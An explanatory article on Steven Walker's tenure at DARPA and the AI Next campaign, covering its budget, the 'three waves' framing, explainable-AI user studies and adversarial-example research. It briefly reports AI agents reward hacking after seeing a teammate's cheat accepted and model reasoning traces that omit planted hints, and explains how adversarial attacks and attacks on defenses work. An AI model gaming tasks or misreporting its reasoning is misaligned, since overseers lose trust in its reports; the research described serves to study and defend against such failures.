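# Steven H. Walker and DARPA's AI Next campaign

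## Walker, DARPA and what the $2 billion covered

Steven H. Walker is an American aerospace engineer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from November 2017 to January 2020. DARPA funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. On 7 September 2018 Walker announced AI Next, a campaign that grouped DARPA's new and existing programs in artificial intelligence under one budget figure of about $2 billion. DARPA sorts AI into three waves. The first is software built from rules that people write, such as tax programs, and the second is machine learning, in which a system learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data. AI Next aimed to help bring about the third wave, in which systems would understand context, adapt to new situations and explain their answers.

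DARPA, founded in 1958, is a small organisation for the money it handles. In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*, Walker (2018) counted about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers who together oversaw about 250 research programs. These managers come from universities, companies and other agencies, stay for three to five years on average, and pay outside teams to do the research. Walker told reporters at a meeting of the Defense Writers Group (2019) that DARPA is "a bottom-up place" where the leadership names the problems that interest it and program managers come back with ideas to fund. A campaign at such an agency is mostly a label for many separate programs, each with its own manager and budget, so the $2 billion is harder to interpret than it looks.

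### Walker's career

Walker's field was aerodynamics. According to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Dr. Steven H. Walker*, he joined an Air Force research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, in 1987, the year he earned his first degree from Notre Dame, and worked there on jet exhaust and noise for ten years. He earned his doctorate from Notre Dame in 1997, then managed Air Force research grants in hypersonics, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound. In 2002 he moved to DARPA's Tactical Technology Office as a program manager, where he started Falcon, a $500 million program with the Air Force on long-duration hypersonic flight and cheaper access to space. He later led that office. He also served as the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, overseeing a research program of about $2 billion a year.

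He became DARPA's deputy director in October 2012 and acting director when Arati Prabhakar left in January 2017. DARPA (2017) announced his permanent appointment on 8 November of that year. Two months later, Walker chose Peter Highnam, a former DARPA program manager, as his deputy (DARPA, 2018). Highnam gave much of the public account of AI Next, and his words are easy to confuse with Walker's. *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, an official news story by Cronk, named Walker as DARPA's witness at a hearing on 12 March 2019, but the written statement for that hearing is Highnam's.

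Walker announced his resignation on 17 December 2019. Aitoro (2019), in *DARPA head resigns, moving on to industry*, gave the effective date as 10 January 2020, and Rivers (2020), in *Former DARPA Head Steven Walker to Join Lockheed as VP, CTO*, reported his next post as chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin. Highnam served as acting director until Victoria Coleman took over in September 2020. DARPA's (2020) announcement of Coleman's arrival mistakenly dated Walker's departure to January 2019. Walker therefore ran the agency for the first 16 months of what he had planned as a five-year campaign.

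### The announcement of 7 September 2018

Walker presented AI Next in his closing remarks at DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary symposium in National Harbor, Maryland. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the campaign three aims. DARPA would center its AI work on contextual reasoning, the third wave of AI. It would apply current and emerging AI to hard security problems. It would also study the inner workings of existing AI, partly so that engineers could offer the performance guarantees that military and safety-critical systems need. Only the first aim went beyond machine learning, so even as Walker described it, the campaign was in good part an effort to use and repair existing technology.

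These aims are separate from the four "strategic imperatives" that Walker had set for the whole agency in a speech two days earlier. *DARPA Director Sets Course for the Future* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2018) reports that he listed AI in that speech as one of several technology races to win, along with microelectronics, synthetic biology and others.

DARPA also divided the campaign into five technical areas, described on its web page *AI Next Campaign*. "New Capabilities" was the use of AI in DARPA's other projects and in the Pentagon's paperwork. "Robust AI" was research into how and when AI systems fail. "Adversarial AI" dealt with deliberate attacks through altered inputs, corrupted training data or ordinary hacking. "High Performance AI" covered faster chips that use less power and ways to train a system on far fewer labelled examples. "Next Generation AI" was the third-wave research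 itself, on common sense and on systems that explain their actions.

Some of DARPA's targets were concrete, such as vetting a person for a security clearance in a week and accrediting a software system in a day. A month later, Highnam's slides, *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), listed two more alongside these as challenges to inspire researchers: designing chips ten times faster with fewer people, and bridging a break in the spinal cord.

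Walker promised to build on the work of private companies. He said DARPA would take on the work that companies avoid because it is too risky or will not pay off soon enough. He ended by crediting Highnam with leading the effort.

### How much money, and how much of it was new

DARPA and Walker described the budget differently on the same day. In its press release, DARPA (2018) promised "more than $2 billion in new and existing programs" over several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Walker, in his speech, called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would cover all of the agency's AI investments. The difference in amount hardly matters, but the scope Walker described is important because it means the total included AI work DARPA was already doing.

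Over five years, $2 billion averages $400 million a year. According to Highnam's slides, DARPA requested $3.4 billion in total for fiscal 2019, so AI Next was about 12 percent of the budget. Walker said in the same speech that 80 of DARPA's 250 programs, or 32 percent, were AI-related. Either the AI programs were much smaller than the average DARPA program, or DARPA counted only part of the cost of programs that merely used AI. The second explanation seems more likely, though DARPA did not publish how it calculated the total.

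Later budget requests fit the plan closely. Inside Defense reported that DARPA asked for $409 million for AI research in fiscal 2020, which was 11 percent of the $3.6 billion total request reported by the American Institute of Physics. *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries*, from the White House, listed $459 million for DARPA's AI research in fiscal 2021. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022) reported a fiscal 2023 request of $412 million for AI out of $4.1 billion, or 10 percent. The three requests average $427 million a year, which would total $2.1 billion over five years. These are proposed amounts, not records of spending, but they suggest that DARPA roughly kept to its announced total and that AI's share of its budget did not grow.

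It is unclear how much of the $2 billion was new, because DARPA did not say what it would have spent on AI without the campaign. In his March 2019 testimony, *Statement of Dr. Peter Highnam*, Highnam (2019) came close to conceding that not all of it was new. He called AI Next "simply a continuing part" of DARPA's historic investment in AI, and wrote that this level of investment had been "years in the making".

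The best evidence of growth is the budget line for "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis", a project in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) that Inside Defense described as DARPA's main AI portfolio. The project received $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 and $96.9 million in fiscal 2019, when Congress added $25 million of the total on its own initiative. DARPA requested $161.2 million for fiscal 2020. Its request for the wider budget heading that contains the project was $65.6 million higher than it had planned for 2020 a year earlier, and DARPA attributed the increase to new AI programs. The increase is about 16 percent of the $409 million.

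DARPA planned to spend $869 million on this project from 2020 to 2024. Five years at the 2018 level would have cost $346 million. The difference, about $520 million, is roughly a quarter of the $2 billion. This estimate is rough because it relies on plans for one project, and AI programs elsewhere in the budget may have grown or shrunk. Still, it indicates that spending did increase, but by much less than the $2 billion headline figure.

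The $2 billion also depends on what counts as AI. It is DARPA's own tally, based on a definition that only DARPA applied. The government's first tally of AI research spending left out defense, and Federal Budget IQ (2019) noted at the time that defense agencies did not release details of their AI budgets. After the Pentagon began reporting, GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* put DARPA's AI research at $44 million for fiscal 2023, about a ninth of the figure that C4ISRNET took from DARPA's own budget plan for the same year. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* raised the question of whether agencies were inflating their AI totals to improve their chances of funding, but nothing shows that DARPA did this.

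The number of programs also varies by source. In September 2018 DARPA had more than 20 programs to advance AI and more than 60 that applied it, which matches Walker's 80. AFP's *US military investing $2 bn in 'next generation' artificial intelligence* (2018), a news agency report of the same day, said the whole sum would go to "around 20 existing and new projects". Six months later Highnam counted more than 24 programs advancing AI and more than 55 using it, though elsewhere in the same statement he put the second figure at more than 60. In May 2019 he told the Defense Writers Group that DARPA had begun ten AI-related programs since the announcement. A later summary, DARPA's *AI Next*, gives "some 50 new and existing programs" without explaining the count. The difference matters because $400 million a year would average $20 million per program across 20 programs, but only $5 million across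 80.

### AI Exploration

One part of AI Next, AI Exploration (AIE), was clearly a new way of working that funded small, short feasibility projects quickly. DARPA had launched it on 20 July 2018, seven weeks before Walker's speech. The agency copied the method from "Disruptioneering", a quick funding process in its Defense Sciences Office (DARPA, *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts*, 2018).

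DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) sets out the rules. DARPA posts a notice on one narrow topic and leaves it open for at least 30 days. Applicants submit unclassified proposals on required templates, and they can read a model contract in advance, which shortens later negotiations. DARPA aims to make its awards within 90 days of the notice. It can move this quickly because it uses "other transactions", agreements outside the government's ordinary purchasing regulations, and pays a fixed sum for each agreed milestone a team reaches.

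A project starts with a feasibility study of three to nine months. If the results are good and money is available, DARPA can pay for a proof of concept lasting another nine to fifteen months. The two phases together should not exceed 18 months, and their value cannot exceed $1 million, including anything the researchers contribute. DARPA planned no purchases beyond these phases, though it kept the right to extend an agreement if the researchers were close to a working prototype.

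Highnam told the Defense Writers Group in May 2019 that awards since September were "getting up to about $50 million". Each award was capped at $1 million, so that means around 50 or more projects in eight months, for 2.5 percent of the campaign's money. He said a graduate student could join a proposal and have funds within three months, well before finishing a master's degree. His examples of topics included building the laws of physics into AI systems, and electrodes that sit near a nerve and recalibrate themselves as scar tissue forms around them. Some topics came from the social sciences. Highnam presented the awards as a way to find out where the large third-wave programs should go. Whether they did so would be the natural test of the scheme, but DARPA's page on the finished campaign lists no results for any topic.

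### The end of the campaign and its successors

DARPA has marked AI Next as complete without giving an end date. The five years Walker announced would have ended in September 2023, and by then the agency had moved on to AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, DARPA's web page for AI Forward, states that the agency had invested more than $2 billion through AI Next since 2018. By that account DARPA met its target, but it again gave no breakdown of the spending.

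AI Forward was far smaller, consisting mainly of two workshops in the summer of 2023 with about 100 people at each. Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described them in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Participants produced some 800 ideas, cut them to 35 and wrote short papers on those. DARPA planned three new AIE topics from the results. Fisher justified AI Forward by saying that "current AI struggles with being trustworthy", which had also been a reason for AI Next.

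By 2023, roughly 70 percent of DARPA's programs involved AI, up from about a third in 2018. Most of the growth was in programs that applied AI. The number meant to advance AI itself rose only from more than 20 to more than 30.

In 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, a joint program for university research on AI interpretability (making the behavior of AI systems understandable to people), control, and robustness against attack. NSF listed 15 research challenges, which leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose. The partners intend to revise the challenges every six months. In its request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year, so they are shorter than AIE projects and can be several times as large. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according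 to its *AI Forge*. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the forum's web page, lists the first funding cycle as closed.

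## The third wave and the limits of machine learning

AI Next described AI's past and future using a scheme older than the campaign. John Launchbury, a computer scientist who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, began speaking of three waves in 2015, according to *The Trajectory of AI*, a notice from Galois, the company he founded. Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the text of his DARPA talk on the subject. Walker inherited the scheme from his predecessor, who used it in her slides.

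### The three waves

In *Powerful But Limited*, Prabhakar described what each wave could and could not do. First-wave software such as TurboTax can reason about narrow problems in a well-defined field, but it cannot learn and handles uncertainty badly. The approach failed outdoors. When DARPA held a race for driverless cars across roughly 150 miles of desert in 2004, no car got further than eight miles, because the vision systems could not reliably tell a shadow from a rock.

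Second-wave systems, such as face recognition, classify and predict well on the specific problem engineers built them for. Teams brought statistical methods to the desert race in 2005, and five cars finished. But Prabhakar described second-wave systems as having "no contextual capability and minimal reasoning ability".

Third-wave systems would build their own explanatory models of the world, and would learn and reason as they encountered new tasks. Launchbury illustrated this with handwriting. A second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read handwritten characters well. A system with a model of how the hand moves to form each numeral could compare a new character with those movements, and might need only one or two examples. Launchbury expected the third wave to combine the first wave's rules, which are good for reasoning, with the second wave's statistics, which are good for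 perceiving.

Highnam's slides of October 2018 label each wave with a verb. The first, from the 1960s to the 1980s, is "describe"; the second, from the 1990s onward, is "recognize"; and the third, which he marked as still emerging, is "explain". He did not think that one wave had replaced another. *Algorithmic Warfare*, from the Pentagon information service DSIAC, quotes him as saying, "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies."

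The scheme defines the first two waves by how engineers build the systems, but the third mostly by what the systems would be able to do. It therefore has no clear place for a statistical model that acquires third-wave abilities through more training, a weakness that became important later.

### Licklider's partnership

At the launch of AI Next, Walker spoke of turning computers into "partners in problem-solving". That aim goes back to the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people should set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into preparatory tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs.

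Licklider also complained that computers of his day could only follow a plan, so "all the alternatives must be foreseen in advance". Walker made nearly the same complaint about machine learning 58 years later. But while Licklider left very unlikely situations to the human partner, DARPA wanted a machine that could recognize a new situation and adapt to it.

Walker wrongly credited DARPA with a paper that Licklider wrote two years before joining the agency. At a March 2018 hearing, Walker dated DARPA's work on AI to 1960, when "our information office director wrote the first paper" (House Armed Services Committee, *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request*, 2019). In 1960 Licklider worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts consulting firm, and according to a footnote in his paper, the Air Force provided most of the funding for the background work. *J.C.R. Licklider's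 Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) dates his arrival at DARPA to 1962, the year the agency founded its computing office.

If Walker meant that Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" was the first paper on AI, that was wrong too. Licklider cited earlier programs that proved theorems and played chess. He expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks, and proposed that people and computers work as partners in the years before that happened.

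### Walker's argument about training data

Walker's case for a third wave has four steps:

1. A learning system fails when conditions differ from its training data.
2. To be dependable, it would therefore need training for every situation it might meet.
3. Nobody can provide such training.
4. Dependable machines therefore need a new kind of AI, one that recognizes new situations and adapts to them.

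Walker told reporters at a Defense Writers Group event that second-wave systems were "very brittle" and that with new data "they tend to start to fail", according to Federal News Network. In DARPA's announcement of the campaign, he said that training "must cover every eventuality, which is not only costly, but ultimately impossible". At the March 2018 hearing, he said that machine learning "really should be called machine training", because engineers fit a machine to a fixed set of data while the environment it works in keeps changing.

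Highnam argued more cautiously. In his Senate statement, he called collecting, labelling and checking data "prohibitively costly and time-consuming", which leaves open whether enough data could do the job. A similar remark in Fox News, "If the underlying data changes then your system was not trained against that", is also Highnam's, not Walker's.

The argument depends on how well a system can generalize, or handle cases absent from its training. Every useful learning system generalizes somewhat. A face recognizer, for example, works on photographs it has never processed. Walker's second step follows only if systems can never generalize far beyond their training. If broad training lets a system handle most unfamiliar cases, it matters much less that training cannot cover them all. In 2018 it was reasonable to think generalization was always this limited, and DARPA was already funding research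 based on that view.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

At the hearing, Walker named lifelong learning as one of DARPA's routes to the third wave. DARPA had announced the four-year Lifelong Learning Machines program in 2017, under Hava Siegelmann. According to DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines*, one part of the program built complete systems that keep learning while they work, and the other studied how animals learn to find mechanisms that could be copied.

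The main obstacle was catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of adjustable numbers. Training on a new task changes those numbers, which can destroy the network's skill at an old one. Pilly (2019), in *DARPA L2M Program*, gave a small example from HRL Laboratories. A network learned to predict the next frame of six Atari video games, one game after another. By the end, its error on old material had risen by 134 percent. When the researchers mixed replays of earlier games into the new training, the increase was under 2 percent.

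The program supported 30 research groups. DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) featured one early result, a robotic limb with animal-like tendons built at the University of Southern California. The limb learned a walking task after five minutes of random movement and could recover when something disturbed its balance. It showed the fast learning from little data that Launchbury had wanted, but only on a single task.

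In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test on five systems from the program. Each worked in its own simulated world: a household, a drone's surroundings, a road network, an open landscape or the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers used five measures to assess whether a system kept its old skills, whether old skills helped with new tasks, whether new tasks improved old skills, and whether the system matched a specialist trained on one task in final performance and in learning speed. To find how learning task B affected task A, for instance, they divided performance on A after learning B by performance on A before, so a result above 1 means that B helped.

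Teledyne's drone system reached the threshold on all five measures, though it had to recognize only a handful of object types, such as emergency vehicles and traffic signs. HRL's driving system reached it on four and lost a little of its earlier skill. The University of Pennsylvania's household robot, which searched for objects, improved its memory score (zero means no forgetting) from -60 to 4 over three evaluations. It still finished 12 percent below systems specialized for a single task.

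Baker and colleagues also found that improving one measure could worsen another. When HRL cut the strength of the mechanism that protects old memories to a tenth, performance relative to specialists rose by about 30 percent, but the system's efficiency in learning from experience fell by about half. The program clearly reduced forgetting, but its systems faced short lists of tasks that their developers had chosen, which are very different from the unforeseen situations in Walker's argument.

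### Machine Common Sense

DARPA launched Machine Common Sense in October 2018, a month after Walker's announcement. In the program's concept paper, *Machine Common Sense*, Gunning (2018) described the problem much as Walker had: "Developers must carefully train or program systems for every situation." Common sense was supposed to help systems handle situations they had not been trained or programmed for. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) gave as examples knowing that an elephant will not fit through a doorway and that people walking into a restaurant are probably hungry. DARPA's call for proposals, itself titled *Machine Common Sense*, also asked for systems able to "monitor the reasonableness of their actions".

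DARPA tried two approaches. One set of teams built models that learn about objects, places and the intentions of others from experience, as infants do. The other built a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web, and DARPA planned to test this store with questions that an average adult could answer.

For the first approach, evaluators borrowed experiments from developmental psychology. In an example from Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids*, an object rolls behind a screen and does not come out, and the AI system has to find it. In a related test, described in IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021), a model is given videos of an agent's behavior and must then judge whether the agent's next actions are expected or surprising. The researchers concluded that to match people on this test, a model must learn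 or start with some account of how agents plan.

The clearest reported successes were in robotics. DARPA (2022) described a four-legged robot from Berkeley that adjusted its walk to changing ground, and a two-legged one from Oregon State that carried sloshing liquids without falling. A robot hand grasped unfamiliar objects with more than 93 percent success, compared with 78 percent for existing methods. The robots handled changed conditions well, but they did so through better and wider training, carried out in simulation. Walker had thought that remedy inadequate, so the results support his argument less than they seem to.

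In that account, DARPA gave no comparable scores for the infant-style tests. Moore's abstract for a talk looking back on the program, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions weaknesses in AI that the program exposed but gives no figures.

### What large language models changed

Large language models reached many of the abilities DARPA wanted by a different route. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis expect larger models with more data to become more intelligent, because they think getting better and better at predicting text requires an underlying model of the world. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, explained this reasoning in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024),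 the transcript of an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS. If the supporters are right, ordinary statistical training produces something like the explanatory models of the third wave without anyone designing them. Language models also draw on the web, as Machine Common Sense's second group of teams had planned to do, but without first turning it into a separate store of facts.

Such a model can often do a new task from a plain-language description, with no further training. Mathematics gives strong evidence that this ability extends beyond familiar material, because a proof that nobody has written cannot be in the training data. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that the company withdrew three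 of them over a sign error. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on only about 9 percent of them, but even that is far more than Walker's picture of pattern recognition allowed for.

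Forecasting is a useful second case because the answers do not exist when the system makes its prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026 and found a statistical tie.

Walker was therefore wrong to treat failure outside the training data as the general rule. No training covers everything, as he said, but developers did not need it to. His conclusion that handling new situations would require a new kind of AI now looks too strong, at least for tasks done in text and code.

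Part of his diagnosis still holds, because chatbots can miss facts that change after training. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that when seven chatbots were tested before the November 2026 elections, 14 percent of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. This is only partial support, because the figure combines outdated information with other mistakes.

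A change of surroundings can also alter how a system behaves. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied AI agents that rarely cheated on tasks when they worked alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. This failure differs from the one Walker described because the agents could do the work honestly. It poses a similar problem for a military buyer, since testing the agents under one set of conditions did not predict their behavior under another.

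The type of task matters as well. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Mathematical answers are much easier to check than a commander's decision in an unfamiliar battle. According to CSIS's transcript, Turek made a similar distinction, saying that language models could help with government paperwork but that this was "a far cry from making a life or death decision". He added that the Pentagon has little data compared with companies that train on the whole internet. Walker's worry about gaps in the training data is therefore more persuasive for defense than for AI in general.

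### How DARPA talked about AI after ChatGPT

Asked in March 2024 where AI stood, Turek spoke of deep learning and scaling rather than waves. He said he did not know how far current methods could go, and doubted that they guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence. He thought better algorithms would be "critical". This is close to Walker's conclusion, but Turek based it on uncertainty, whereas Walker had called the existing approach impossible. Launchbury, by then back at Galois, had returned to the three waves in 2023 to explain ChatGPT and similar models.

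Launchbury's idea of combining rules with statistics also persisted at DARPA. Turek described the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest to find and fix software flaws, and suggested that a good entry might pair a language model with an older system that reasons by explicit rules. The OpenAI manuscripts with checkable proofs use a simple form of this pairing, in which a learned model writes the argument and a program built on logical rules can verify it.

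## Explaining answers and resisting deception

Walker's other main complaint about machine learning was that soldiers could not trust it. In early 2018 he told reporters that third-wave research would be important "if you want the warfighter to trust the machine", according to Federal News Network. In 2016, as deputy director, he had already spoken of future machines that could explain themselves to their users (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smart People and Smart Machines*). In 2017, as acting director, he called much of AI "a black box" that is right 90 percent of the time, and added that in the last 10 percent "sometimes it really screws up" (C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine*).

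A soldier who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90 times in 100 will also be right 90 times in 100. To do better, the soldier has to reject some of the ten wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. In his March 2018 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Walker allowed for this by setting the goal that users should "appropriately trust" AI. This is hard because, as Prabhakar had pointed out, image classifiers, when wrong, "are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". She showed a photo of a baby with a toothbrush that a machine had taken for a baseball bat. People who expect a machine to make human mistakes will therefore miss many of its errors.

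Explanations might help, but an explanation can be good in one way and not in others. It can persuade people that an answer is right, accurately show how the system reached the answer, or help people judge when to rely on the system. For example, an explanation that cites gun barrels and tracks may convince an analyst that a photo shows a tank, even if the classifier reacted to the mud in the background. A printout of every number in the network would accurately show how it reached its answer, but people couldn't use it.

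### The Explainable AI program

DARPA began planning Explainable AI (XAI) in 2015 and started the research in May 2017, six months before Walker's permanent appointment. Walker nevertheless testified that it was "at the center" of the push for a third wave of AI. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation.

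*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The program was therefore meant to help people decide when to rely on a system and to make its answers more convincing. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, divides the work into training models that are easier to explain, designing the interface that presents the explanation, and finding out what makes an explanation effective.

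Turek described three technical approaches in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Some teams used models whose structure people can follow, such as a decision tree, which is a chain of simple questions. Others modified neural networks to learn more understandable features or to produce explanations along with their answers. The rest left the original system unchanged and varied its inputs to infer roughly how it worked.

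RISE, a technique that XAI helped fund, is an example of experimenting from outside. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used it on a photo of several sheep in which a classifier had detected a cow. RISE makes many copies of the photo, hides random parts of each, and records the classifier's "cow" score for each copy. A pixel's importance is the average score over all the copies in which it is visible.

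Suppose the cow score is 0.8 whenever the one black sheep is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden. Pixels on the black sheep have an importance of 0.8. If the masks hide the sheep half the time, a patch of grass gets about 0.45, because the score does not depend on whether the grass is visible. The black sheep therefore stands out on a heat map of these values. Petsiuk and colleagues found this pattern with a classifier that recognized the white sheep but took the black one for a cow. They suggested that its training photos included few black sheep, but this was a guess, since a heat map can show which part of a photo mattered but not why.

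They also devised a test of faithfulness that does not depend on human opinion. A classifier might detect cows by the grass around them, and a faithful map would then highlight the grass, which human judges would probably mark as wrong. The "deletion" test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. A steep fall means that the map highlighted the pixels the answer depended on. Only experiments with people can establish whether the map helps anyone make a better decision.

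### What the user studies found

XAI's researchers ran such experiments with about 12,700 participants. They guided about 1,900 of them through the tasks, while the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, some of them on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that didn't. This is weak evidence that the explanations were useful, because people may also prefer an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. The performance findings are more informative, and they show that explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases, which is encouraging for Walker's last 10 percent. But the effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse, which is a serious drawback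 for a soldier with seconds to decide.

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested a system that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its answers by showing examples it had learned from. Radiologists in the study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had learned how the system behaved, which should help them catch its errors. The result does not show that they diagnosed more patients correctly.

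Some results contradicted DARPA's expectation that the most accurate systems would be the hardest to explain. A Berkeley technique called guided zoom checks whether a classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence it relied on in training, and uses the comparison to correct its answers. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on photos of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. Berkeley researchers also found that letting users advise a self-driving system raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

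DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them study many different ones, so the results do not show which technique is best. The psychology team described how explanation works but could not turn its descriptions into the computational model DARPA had requested. When the program ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

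How people use an explanation also matters. In one experiment, some participants followed a structured procedure, modelled on an after-action review, to assess an AI system. They found more of the flaws in its reasoning than participants without the procedure, and more of the flaws they reported were real.

The XAI program was unusual in testing its methods on so many people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 percent, had validated their methods with human users. That percentage somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the papers made no claim about human users, but about half of those that did had not tested the claim. Researchers now have many ways to generate explanations but much less evidence on whether those explanations improve decisions.

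Large language models have made this gap more important, because they can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer. Many also write out their reasoning before they reply. This can reveal a lot, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 found that this reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer. For example, a model may follow a hint that researchers planted in the question and then justify its answer without mentioning the hint. Hosea Siu, a co-author of the MIT Lincoln Laboratory review, argued that putting an AI system's output into ordinary language is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it explainable. Machines now readily offer explanations, as Walker hoped, but users still cannot assume that these explanations reflect how the machines reached their answers.

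### Adversarial examples

A user who understands a system's ordinary mistakes may still be unprepared for an opponent who causes mistakes on purpose. Walker said in 2018 that AI systems "can be tricked easily" and that DARPA was only starting to study how.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The best-known demonstration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy of Google. A classifier labelled a photo as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Highnam later showed this example to senators.

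The researchers explained the effect with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1, and an attacker can shift each input by only 0.01. The attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so that every shift pushes the score down. The total change is:

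1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If any score above zero means "panda", a photo that scored 0.6 now scores -0.4 and gets a different label. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and even a small color photo contains more than 100,000 numbers.

Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. Their attack calculates, for each pixel, which direction of change would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel a small step in that direction. The attack works, but their explanation for it is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the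 linear explanation assumes.

One remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks during training and teach the network the correct answers. In the 2014 experiments with handwritten digits, this cut the error rate of one type of network under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When the network was still fooled, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4 percent, so a user could not have relied on low confidence to spot errors.

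The researchers also found that examples made to fool one network often fool another. An attacker can therefore develop them on a substitute network without access to the target.

### GARD

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. The announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), illustrated the danger with an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. In it, Siegelmann, who also managed Lifelong Learning Machines, set a high goal: "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived."

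DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, described an arms race that the defenders were losing. Researchers would design a defense against a known attack, and others would soon find an attack that got past it. Even adversarial training, one of the more promising defenses, protects only against changes that are small by a particular measure. A sticker that completely changes a few pixels can still fool a network trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel. Keeping a network's design secret does not stop attacks developed on a substitute network.

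*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) described attacks that got past all thirteen of the published defenses it examined. Each attack was designed to exploit a likely weakness found by searching the defense's paper and code. The paper argued that a defense needs to survive an attacker who knows how it works before anyone can call it effective, but it did not conclude that the underlying ideas were worthless.

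GARD had three groups of researchers. The first worked on the theory of what makes a learning system vulnerable. The second designed defenses meant to work against whole classes of attack, on sound and video as well as images. The third built a testbed and tested the defenses under realistic conditions, including attacks on physical objects.

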